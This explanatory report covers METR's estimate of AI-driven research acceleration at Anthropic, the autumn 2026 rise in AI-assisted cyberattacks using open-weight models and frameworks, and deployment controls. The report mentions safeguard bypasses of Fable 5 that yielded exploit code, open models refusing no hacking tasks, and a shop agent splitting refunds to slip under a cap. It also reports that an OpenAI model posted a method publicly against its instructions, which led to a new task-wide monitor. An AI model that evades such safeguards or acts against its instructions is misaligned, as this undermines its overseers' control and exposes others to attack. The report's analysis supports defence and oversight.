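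Other reasonable ways of analysing Anthropic's scores give speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. Even 1.1 is an acceleration, but it would hardly matter. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not carry over to more complex work.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, that share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.8 times its old level.

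Readers cannot check that share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, but much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have fairly good evidence that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but they have to rely mainly on METR's judgement about why.

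### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold for this kind of acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause.

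In August, Anthropic's public risk report said the speedup from AI had not yet reached a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was also just below 2, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

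Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November it stated that it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the observed progress was already enough. The policy accepts either basis, but outsiders cannot test a company's private expectations.

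### What the staff poll measured

In April, the main public evidence of how much AI helped Anthropic's staff was a poll about Mythos Preview, in which employees typically reported a fourfold increase in productivity. The informal poll ran on the company's Slack workspace and drew 130 replies. It was opt-in, so enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also had to choose from fixed options, and the question used an uplift of 1.25 as an example, which may have lowered some answers. Anthropic warned that quick reactions would not give reliable figures, partly because many employees now do different work.

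That change in the work is a serious problem for any such poll. Suppose an engineer asks a model for a diagram of a project's tasks and gets it in ten minutes instead of four hours. The job went 24 times as fast, but nobody would have made the diagram without the model. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its own survey of AI users.

People can misjudge even how much AI speeds up their work. Kwa cites a 2025 METR experiment in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have much more practice with AI, so their error is probably smaller. But METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey, about Opus 4.6, gave little evidence about risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

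Greenblatt proposes a stricter measure he calls serial labour acceleration. A value of four means that AI is as useful as having employees who work without AI but do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. His rough guess for Mythos Preview was about 1.55.

Kwa's estimate, based on the amount of code, is higher. If researchers spent a share β of their time on code before AI, and their code output has since grown by a factor *M*, their total output has grown by a factor of *M* to the power β. For example, if they spent half their time on code and now produce eight times as much code, their total output has grown by a factor of about 2.8.

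This figure barely depends on whether code can replace other kinds of work. If it can't, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become far faster, which would free time for everything else. If code can replace other work, they would spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speedup would account for the extra code. Kwa's estimates for a wide range of assumptions all fall between about 2.6 and 3.1.

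The line count is weaker evidence because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same function. If it writes 1.83 times as many, a rough estimate from the 2025 experiment, and helps less with the most important code, Kwa's figure falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5, which assumes that AI helps only with code.

### Why fourfold help is not fourfold progress

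Researchers have to test their ideas in experiments, and speeding up their work does not speed up the computers that run those experiments. In a simple formula, progress equals labour to the power *a* multiplied by computing power to the power 1 − *a*. If computing power stays the same, four times as much labour multiplies progress by 4 to the power *a*, which is 1.74 when *a* is 0.4.

Greenblatt estimates that a true fourfold speedup of the staff would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, which fits an exponent *a* of 0.4. Anthropic's system card estimated that doubling progress would take about ten times the uplift the company observed, or roughly a fortyfold uplift, which fits an *a* of about 0.19 (ln 2/ln 40). These exponents are for comparing the two estimates, neither of which was made with this one-step formula.

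Greenblatt's own calculation uses an exponent of 0.55 for labour in research on algorithms, so fourfold labour produces about 2.15 times the progress. He assumes that algorithms provide two-thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect, provide the rest. The weighted average is an overall speedup of about 1.75 times. He also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give overall speedups of about 1.3 and 2.1 times.

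Cotra reasons similarly. To double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Maintaining the faster pace also takes more and more labour as researchers use up the easy improvements. She estimates the uplift needed by November 2026 at about tenfold.

| Estimate | Labour uplift that doubles progress | Equivalent *a* | Progress from fourfold labour |
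|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa, research progress only | 3.5 | 0.55 | 2.1 times |
| Greenblatt, all AI progress | 5.3 | about 0.4 | 1.75 times |
| Cotra, after months of acceleration | about 10 | 0.30 | 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.3 times |

Kwa estimates that eight times the code is equivalent to 2.8 times the labour. Applying Greenblatt's two steps to that figure gives 1.8 times the progress in algorithms, and then 1.5 times the overall progress.

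Cotra's figure of ten is close to the roughly twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff now report informally, but this only weakly supports it, because these reports have the same problems as the poll. If the uplift were truly twelvefold, Greenblatt's formula would give almost three times the old pace, but METR found only about twice. The staff may be overstating the help, or new improvements may already be much harder to find, as Cotra argues.

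### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out training runs as the cause of the acceleration, but laboratories also use computing power to test ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become *K* times as productive has good reason to give them *K* times as much computing power for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, progress in algorithms then rises by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*. Labour accounts for 55% of that increase on a logarithmic scale. If METR's 80% includes both effects, AI's direct share is 44% and the extra computing power's share is 36%.

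Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives. Chips may have been too scarce or expensive for the company to expand its experiments that much, in which case AI would deserve more of the credit. The extra experiments would also have been less worthwhile without AI to propose and program them, so the two causes are hard to separate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how laboratories allocate their computing power. Figures that separated the computing power used for experiments from that used for training and serving customers would test Tadepalli's assumption directly.

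### When the loop strengthens or fades

Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency, the capability a laboratory gets from a given amount of computing power, makes its staff *L* times as productive, and that the next doubling takes *D* times as much research. If computing power stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of *L*ᵃ, where *a* measures how strongly research speed depends on staff productivity. The next doubling then takes *D*/*L*ᵃ times as long as the last. The loop strengthens if this ratio is below 1 and fades if it is above 1.

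If *L* is 1.5 and *D* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 4% less time than the one before when the exponent *a* is 0.55, but about 11% more when *a* is 0.19. Whether there is a self-reinforcing loop can therefore depend on which value of *a* is correct.

Even a feedback loop that gets stronger can be slow. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 4% less time than the one before, the tenth still takes about four months. If the reduction is 30% instead, the tenth takes about a week.

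Cotra argues that if AI has already doubled the pace of progress, better models should raise it again, and that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next twelve months. Informed outsiders had also expected a smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

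Models have also begun to do work that people once kept for themselves. In April, Anthropic said the acceleration was concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. By June, it reported that agents had chosen hypotheses and run all the experiments for an AI safety problem. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week. In records of real research, a model chose a better next step than the human 64% of the time. Success on a problem with a measurable gap is weaker evidence that models can choose which problems to study.

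Computing power is growing too. Kwa assumes that it triples every year, which alone multiplies research progress by about 1.6 a year. If it grew eightfold in two years while AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast. Better models also bring in revenue that buys more computing power, as Todd describes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. This second loop would continue even if models contributed nothing to research.

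The argument that the effects will fade depends on the parts of research that AI does not speed up. If AI speeds up only half of a researcher's work, and the two halves must be done in proportion, total output can at most double. Kwa points out that code output could then at most double too, so an eightfold rise in code is evidence against such a strict limit, unless most of the extra code has little value. Human review could still limit progress. Anthropic expects that people will increasingly be left with only the work of reviewing what models write, and if they cannot keep up, they will become the bottleneck, as maintainers did for reports of software flaws. In one of the company's scenarios, progress levels off because more data and computing power do not give models the judgement of the best researchers, or because chips and electricity run short.

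*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) supports both sides. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in ability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If algorithms provide nearly all progress instead of two-thirds, then under Greenblatt's formula the staff would need to work only 3.5 times as fast to double progress. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which suggests a lower exponent for labour. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling progress would take about a tenfold speedup, even if all progress came from algorithms. A laboratory may need far more computing power to work out how to train a model than to train it.

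METR's figure of 1.9 compares the average pace in two periods, so it can't show whether the pace rose once and stayed there or is still rising. If the loop is strengthening, each new group of internal models should exceed the old trend by more than the measured increase would predict. The laboratory would see this before outsiders, who would have to wait for it to release those models or their scores.

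## Open-weight models and the cyberattacks of autumn 2026

A laboratory decides who can use its newest model and can monitor what they do with it. It loses that control when another developer publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, because anyone can download that model and add it to their existing software. In autumn 2026, officials in Britain, Japan and the United States reported more cyberattacks by people using AI, and the British officials named cheap open models as one of the causes. Each attacker decided when to change models, rather than being switched to a better one by a supplier on a chosen day, so any improvement they had in common came from what was available to all of them.

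### The official reports

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) did not see the rise in attacks immediately. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of software patches but no comparable increase in attacks. Six weeks later, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen attacks rise as much as discovered flaws. On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements are compatible if attacks rose less than discovered flaws did, or if victims took weeks to report attacks. The press accounts of the NCSC's post give no count, so it is hard to say how steep the rise was.

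Companies in Japan must report actual or suspected leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission. The commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026) gives monthly counts of the reports that involved unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | Reports of more than 1 million people affected | Share with number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 3% |
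| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 7% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 8% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 19% |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 24% |

In early October, the commission received reports five times as fast as in September and nine times as fast as in spring. It had received only 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The commission's table does not show how many attackers used AI. ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026) reports that Japan's National Cybersecurity Office considered it highly likely that attackers were using AI to choose targets and break in.

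The American warning came on 5 December. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says the campaigns began by October at the latest and have hit several critical sectors around the world. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence, not an ability beyond that of any person. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that a presidential order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The FBI did not identify the attackers or say which agencies they had targeted.

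Officials attributed most of a series of outages in the United States that autumn to technical problems rather than attacks. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the outages appear to have come partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found. If so, better models indirectly caused some of the disruption by finding flaws that people then patched.

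### How ability reaches open-weight models

The strongest models have consistently been closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer. Open-weight models reach a similar level some months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated on 16 October that the lag in cybersecurity is six to seven months. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, the average lag in 2026 is four months, so a forecast of open-weight models' cyber ability based on that index could be two or three months too early.

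Adding the lag to a closed model's release date shows roughly when attackers could download an open-weight model of the same level. Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished the 32-step simulated attack, came out in February. By Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, open-weight models would have reached that level in August or September, and the level of Claude Mythos Preview between early October and early November. By the AI Security Institute's shorter estimate, they could have matched Mythos Preview in August. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, attacks began to rise while most open-weight models were still weaker than Mythos Preview.

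Some open-weight models had already caught up on particular tasks. Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In tests the Atlantic Council described, Mythos Preview had done similar, though not identical, work for about $2,000.

An open-weight model can also be more useful to a criminal than its lag in ability suggests. A closed model may refuse to help, and its supplier can ban the user. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber use in the year to March 2026, but nobody can ban the user of a downloaded model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks.

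### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, to limit what the model could do rather than rely on refusals. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%.

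The removal therefore cancelled about a sixth of the gain over the older model (9.5 of 57.5 points). It would matter more in attacks with many steps. If an attack required ten independent tasks of the kind in the test, a model with a 90.5% success rate on each task would complete 37% of attacks. At 81% it would complete 12%, and at 33% about one in 65,000. Even the reduced model would be a very large improvement for someone who had been using the older one. Missing knowledge is harder to restore than a refusal is to bypass, but people who have the weights could try to restore it with further training.

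Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot have started the rise in attacks and could at most have added to later ones. Its weights became public on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The British increase had begun about two months before that date, and Japan's count of 830 reports had ended 19 days before it.

### Ability, cost, tools and reporting

The number of breach reports is the product of five quantities: the number of attackers, the number of targets each one tries, the share of attempts that succeed, the share of breaches that companies report, and the number of reports per reported breach. A ninefold increase could come from a rise of only about 55% in each (1.55⁵ ≈ 9), without a large change in any one of them.

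A jump in ability would mainly raise the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Better open-weight models probably did raise that share, but the timing doesn't fit closely. Uren (2026) had already argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had closed the gap. If he was right, attackers had the ability for about three months before officials noticed more attacks. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, says many of the groups the company tracks do well enough with older open models whose safeguards are easy to overcome.

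Cheaper access lets an attacker try more targets, even if the success rate stays the same. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open models cost much less to run than closed ones of similar ability. The NCSC also blames illegal resellers, who sell access to models that buyers could not otherwise use or afford, so their customers do not have to wait for an open-weight model. No public figures show how many attackers bought access this way.

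A gradual fall in cost can cause a sudden rise in attacks. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and each success earns the attacker $500, so an attempt earns $5 on average. An attempt that costs $8 is not worth making, but once the cost falls to $4, every target of this kind is worth trying, even though the model has not improved.

Better tools match the dates more closely. The attackers put models into frameworks, a type of scaffold that security teams built for testing their own defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that the best-known framework was released free in July, was being misused by August, and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. It kept spreading. A scan had found 8,427 exposed copies by 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after 8 October. Some copies belonged to researchers and defenders, and those that appeared after 8 October cannot explain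 Japan's reports from early October. Anthropic had noticed earlier that the most dangerous of its banned users had come to differ from the rest in how they orchestrated the model's work rather than in technical skill.

Tools and models also depend on each other. Loui described an attack on a health care organisation in Argentina in which the attacker gave only rudimentary instructions and the agent broke in within 90 minutes. A framework adds little if its model cannot work unsupervised for that long. But once many people have the framework, each can use the next open-weight model almost immediately, so the tools become an overhang.

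### How much of Japan's rise is fuller reporting

Japanese officials drew a lot of attention to data leaks during these 16 days. A minister warned the public on 6 October, and the commission's *「大規模な漏えい等事案を踏まえた対応について（注意喚起）」の公表* (2026) announced an alert the next day. On 8 October the government asked ministries to pass on details of cases, and on 9 October it warned companies. Some companies probably checked their systems and reported suspected leaks that they would otherwise have missed. The growing share of reports with an unknown number of victims fits this explanation.

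One attack can also produce many reports, because a supplier and its clients may each report it to the commission. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), a news report by Jiji Press, describes a November attack on one online service that affected about 2,200 companies. In the survey it cites, breaches at suppliers of such services rose from fewer than ten per month before the autumn to 52 of 237 in November.

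Suppose 90 attacks in one month include two on suppliers with 30 clients each, and everyone affected files a report. The commission receives 150 reports. If the next month has 200 attacks, 20 of them on such suppliers, it receives 800. Attacks slightly more than doubled, but reports grew more than fivefold. A separate count suggests a gap of about this size between growth in attacks and growth in reports. Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), from a Turkish news site, gives 193 incidents at Japanese companies in October, 2.4 times the September figure.

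Fuller reporting probably does not explain the whole increase. Reports had been rising since July, before the alerts. Leaks affecting more than a million people went from 5 in September to 22 in 16 days, an eightfold increase in the daily rate. Companies had probably not been overlooking that many leaks of that size. Some of the 22 may be duplicate reports.

### Familiar weaknesses

The NCSC's account is strong evidence that no new kind of attack suddenly appeared. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its finding that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper, but the agency wrote that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. In earlier casework, reported in *AI Security 2026* (2026),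 the security company Sophos likewise found attackers carrying out familiar operations faster, with little evidence of new types of attack.

Better tools and cheaper access are therefore the best-supported explanation for most of the rise, though improved open-weight models were also necessary. The attackers' systems may also have become more capable. As the calculation for the 32-step attack showed, a more reliable model can finish a chain of ordinary steps that its predecessor could not. The NCSC credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability".

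It doesn't make the attacks harmless either. Many organisations had left known weaknesses open because attackers seldom had time to look for them. If the kitchen-appliance shop has a weakness with a 5% chance of being found in a year, ten times as many independent searches raise that chance to 40%. Good practice would protect the shop, but thousands of organisations had to catch up at once, when maintainers already had a backlog of flaws to patch. Companies that help victims may have become another bottleneck. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some were refusing work, though others in the industry disagreed that they were struggling.

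The agency mainly sees attacks that victims notice, so its records are less likely to include a quiet attack using an unknown flaw than a noisy one. The agency also warns that future frameworks may be designed to avoid detection.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers could learn more from attempted attacks than from reported breaches. Security companies run decoy systems that record every attempt, and these records do not depend on victims choosing to report.

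| Measurement | If models became more capable | If access became cheaper | If companies reported more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts on decoy systems | Little change | Rise | No change |
| Success rate against the same defences | Rise | Little change | No change |
| Separate breaches, by date of attack | Rise | Rise | Little change |
| Reports per breach | Little change | Little change | Rise |

Better tools could raise both the number of attempts and the success rate, so these measurements would not distinguish better tools from better models. To separate the two, researchers would have to test the old and new models in both the old and new frameworks, on the same simulated network and with the same budget. Records from attackers' own servers would show which models they used and when they switched. If suppliers published how many resold accounts they shut down each month, researchers could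 also estimate how many attackers were using closed models.

Comparing countries would also help, because anyone in the world can download an open-weight model or a free framework, while the Japanese alerts could affect reporting only in Japan. The British and American warnings suggest that the rise was international, but neither included monthly counts to compare with Japan's.

The next test of whether ability limits attackers may come in spring 2027. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) after two models completed the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated attack. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the agency as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability". GPT-6 Astra, the earlier of the two models, appeared in September, so Epoch AI's lag would put an open-weight equivalent in March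 or April. If ability is the limit, successful attacks on well-protected networks should increase soon afterwards, even if costs and tools stay the same.

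## Restricted releases, staged updates and fresh approval

If attackers get an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra in spring 2027, defenders will have had about six months to prepare. Developers and governments can give defenders more time by restricting who may use a new model. Customers can introduce a model gradually and cap what it may do, which limits the damage if it behaves unexpectedly. Companies and regulators can also require fresh approval for a changed system, so that someone checks for outdated assumptions before it is used again.

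### Mythos Preview and its partners

A restricted release lets defenders use a new ability first and delays its spread to attackers. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations and named eleven of them, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic explained in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

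The head start was short. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at the 32-step attack, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. Open-source maintainers later managed three patches a day, a rate that would produce about 200 patches in nine weeks. Mozilla fixed twice that many flaws in April alone, so the delay most helped organisations that could already repair their software quickly.

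Anthropic continued to restrict hacking after it released Fable 5. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Anthropic had therefore replaced a limit on who could use the model with a limit on what most people could do with it. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals who can show they qualify.

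### The US government's limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government stepped in. It later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well.

| Model | Limit began (2026) | Who had access during the limit | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | No customers | Government lifted its controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June | No customers, then about 100 US companies and agencies from 26 June | Government lifted its controls on 30 June, but Anthropic still limits access |
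| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | About 20 companies | Public launch on 9 July |

Anthropic restricted access because the US government ordered it to. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

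The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit what attackers could do. This account comes from Anthropic, which had lost the use of its best product, and the government gave no details of its reasons in its letter.

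Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models.

The order forced any company that had rebuilt its agent around Fable 5 to move it to a weaker model that evening, even if the company had specified a fixed version. There was no time to test whether the agent's prompts and tools still worked.

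OpenAI's limit on the release was formally voluntary. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI began with a small group of partners at the government's request, although the model had not reached the company's own critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the group at about 20 companies, all approved by the government. On the same day, the government allowed roughly 100 companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

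The preview lasted 13 days. During that time, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI clearance, because an executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing. Sam Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking to officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). That suggests the delay had some effect on the product, but with no immediate release for comparison, it is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm.

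Both companies objected to the process. OpenAI argued that such limits also keep defenders from using the best tools. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wants a law with clear and transparent procedures. Without such a law, customers cannot plan for a model being withdrawn.

Later that summer OpenAI chose a narrower limit itself. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly while at first reserving its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers. This kind of limit slows the spread of one dangerous ability, but the jump in the model's other abilities still reaches every customer at once.

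### Fixed versions and their costs

Customers who pin a model (name a fixed version) can choose when to change it. They have time to test the new one, and their systems do not all change on the same day.

Pinning a model does not prevent every change. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, advise companies to test their prompts continuously, because suppliers update and retire models on their own timetable and an unannounced update can change how a whole application behaves. Suppliers can also change the safeguards around a model. When Fable 5 returned in July, its new classifier sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so an agent could begin a task with one model and continue with another even though nobody had edited its configuration.

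A pinned model also keeps its old flaws. If a trick works on the kitchen-appliance shop's model but not on the next version, customers can keep using the trick until the shop updates.

Postponed updates also add up. Suppose a supplier releases a model every two months and each one makes 20% fewer errors per step. A customer who always updates can complete tasks about 25% longer each time (1/0.8). A customer who keeps the old model for a year and then switches to the sixth new one can complete tasks nearly four times as long (1/0.8⁶ ≈ 3.8), and the people who check the agent's work have to adapt to a year of progress at once.

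If the supplier retires the old version at the end of that year, every customer who has waited makes this jump by the same deadline. Pinning can therefore turn many small shared changes into one large one. Suppliers could avoid this by giving customers different retirement dates, though they would have to keep old models running longer.

### Trials and rollbacks

A company can give the new model a small share of its work before it switches fully. Suppose the old model gets 1% of the shop's refunds wrong and the new one gets 2% wrong. The shop has to examine about 1,000 of the new model's refunds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the shop handles 1,000 refunds a day and gives the new model 5% of them, the trial takes 20 days, while a full switch would provide the same evidence in one day.

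With either a full switch or a trial, the shop makes about ten extra mistakes before it has enough evidence. The trial reduces mistakes only if they take time to come to light. If the shop learns of each one ten days later, a full switch causes about 110 extra mistakes before it can react (11 days at 10 a day), while the trial causes about 15 (30 days at half a mistake a day). Small trials are therefore most useful for problems that are slow to appear, such as the effects of flattery on ChatGPT's users.

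Small trials are much less useful for detecting an overload. If 40 shops will each book ten more couriers a day with the new model, trials on 5% of their work add only 20 bookings a day in total. The courier firm hardly notices, and then gets the other 380 when the shops finish their trials. No shop could have predicted this surge from its own results.

Automatic rollback returns the software to the old model when a measurement such as cost or the error rate passes a set limit. This works only if the old model still fits the data and tools around it, which the old code at Knight Capital did not, and if someone has chosen the right measurement. For example, a rule based on errors would not react when a better model sends the courier firm too many correct bookings.

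OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted actions by a model for very long tasks that only the company's own staff could use. Tests before deployment had not covered these actions. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action alone. When it replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

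Restricting access to a model, as the pause did, does not keep its results from spreading. Against its instructions, the model had already posted on a public website a faster method for training small language models. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had seen it, and several later record-setting entries in the same contest built on it.

### Limits on spending and actions

Limits on spending and actions work even when nobody understands the new model. The shop's cap of 200 euros per refund failed because the model could split a large refund into smaller ones. A daily cap of 5,000 euros on all refunds combined would still hold. If an employee checks the account every morning, the shop can lose at most one day's allowance before someone notices.

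A similar cap can limit how far an error spreads between agents. In the earlier example of a more persuasive model, *R* was 1.2 because each agent sent its output to five others. If the scaffold limits each agent to three recipients, *R* falls to 0.72 and an error reaches between three and four agents on average. The cap also makes useful information spread less.

Stock exchanges apply limits to the whole market. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20%, it stops for the day. These limits work without anyone having to identify which firm or program caused the fall. A courier firm could protect itself similarly by capping the number of bookings it accepts each hour, whichever shops they come from.

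Halts can also provoke the behaviour they are supposed to stop. China introduced a stock-market trading halt in January 2016 and suspended it within the first week of trading, after it appeared to make investors sell faster before trading stopped. Agents that know about a booking limit might likewise book couriers earlier than they need them.

### Suspending and revalidating an agent

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a stricter procedure for agents at financial institutions. The company keeps a register of its agents, with their models, instructions, tools and the other agents they rely on. An agent without a valid entry cannot run. The software regularly asks the supplier which version of the model is in use, and when the version changes, the company takes four steps:

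1. It suspends the agent and marks it as awaiting revalidation.
2. It discards the old baseline, which is a numerical average of the agent's written reasoning on approved test cases, along with the record of its recent work.
3. It tests the agent again and builds a new baseline. For the agents with the highest risk, this includes attempts to manipulate them and extreme values for their tools.
4. It reinstates the agent only if it passes. The two higher of the three risk tiers allow no exceptions.

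The software detects later changes by comparing the baseline with the average of the agent's last 100 tasks. The drift score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A score above a set threshold triggers a human review, and one above 1.5 times the threshold takes the agent offline. If the company kept the old baseline after a model change, it might get false alarms or, worse, false reassurance.

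The threshold has to allow for ordinary variation. When Narayanan and Nagaraj set it by comparing two halves of the test cases, it flagged about 90% of unchanged agents in the highest tier, because an average over 100 recent tasks varies more than an average over 250 test cases. Using the real sample sizes solved this. Their settings still allow each agent a false alarm in 5% of monitoring periods in the high tier, 1% in the middle tier and 10% in the low tier. In their example, with 4, 6 and 7 agents in those tiers, that means about one false alarm per period.

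Revalidation also takes work. The three tiers require at least 500, 200 and 50 examples of reasoning per agent, and people must approve at least 10% of them. For the 17 agents, this means 3,550 examples, of which people read 355. At ten minutes each, the reading alone takes 59 hours. A bank can manage that once a year, but a small shop would find it much harder to do every two months.

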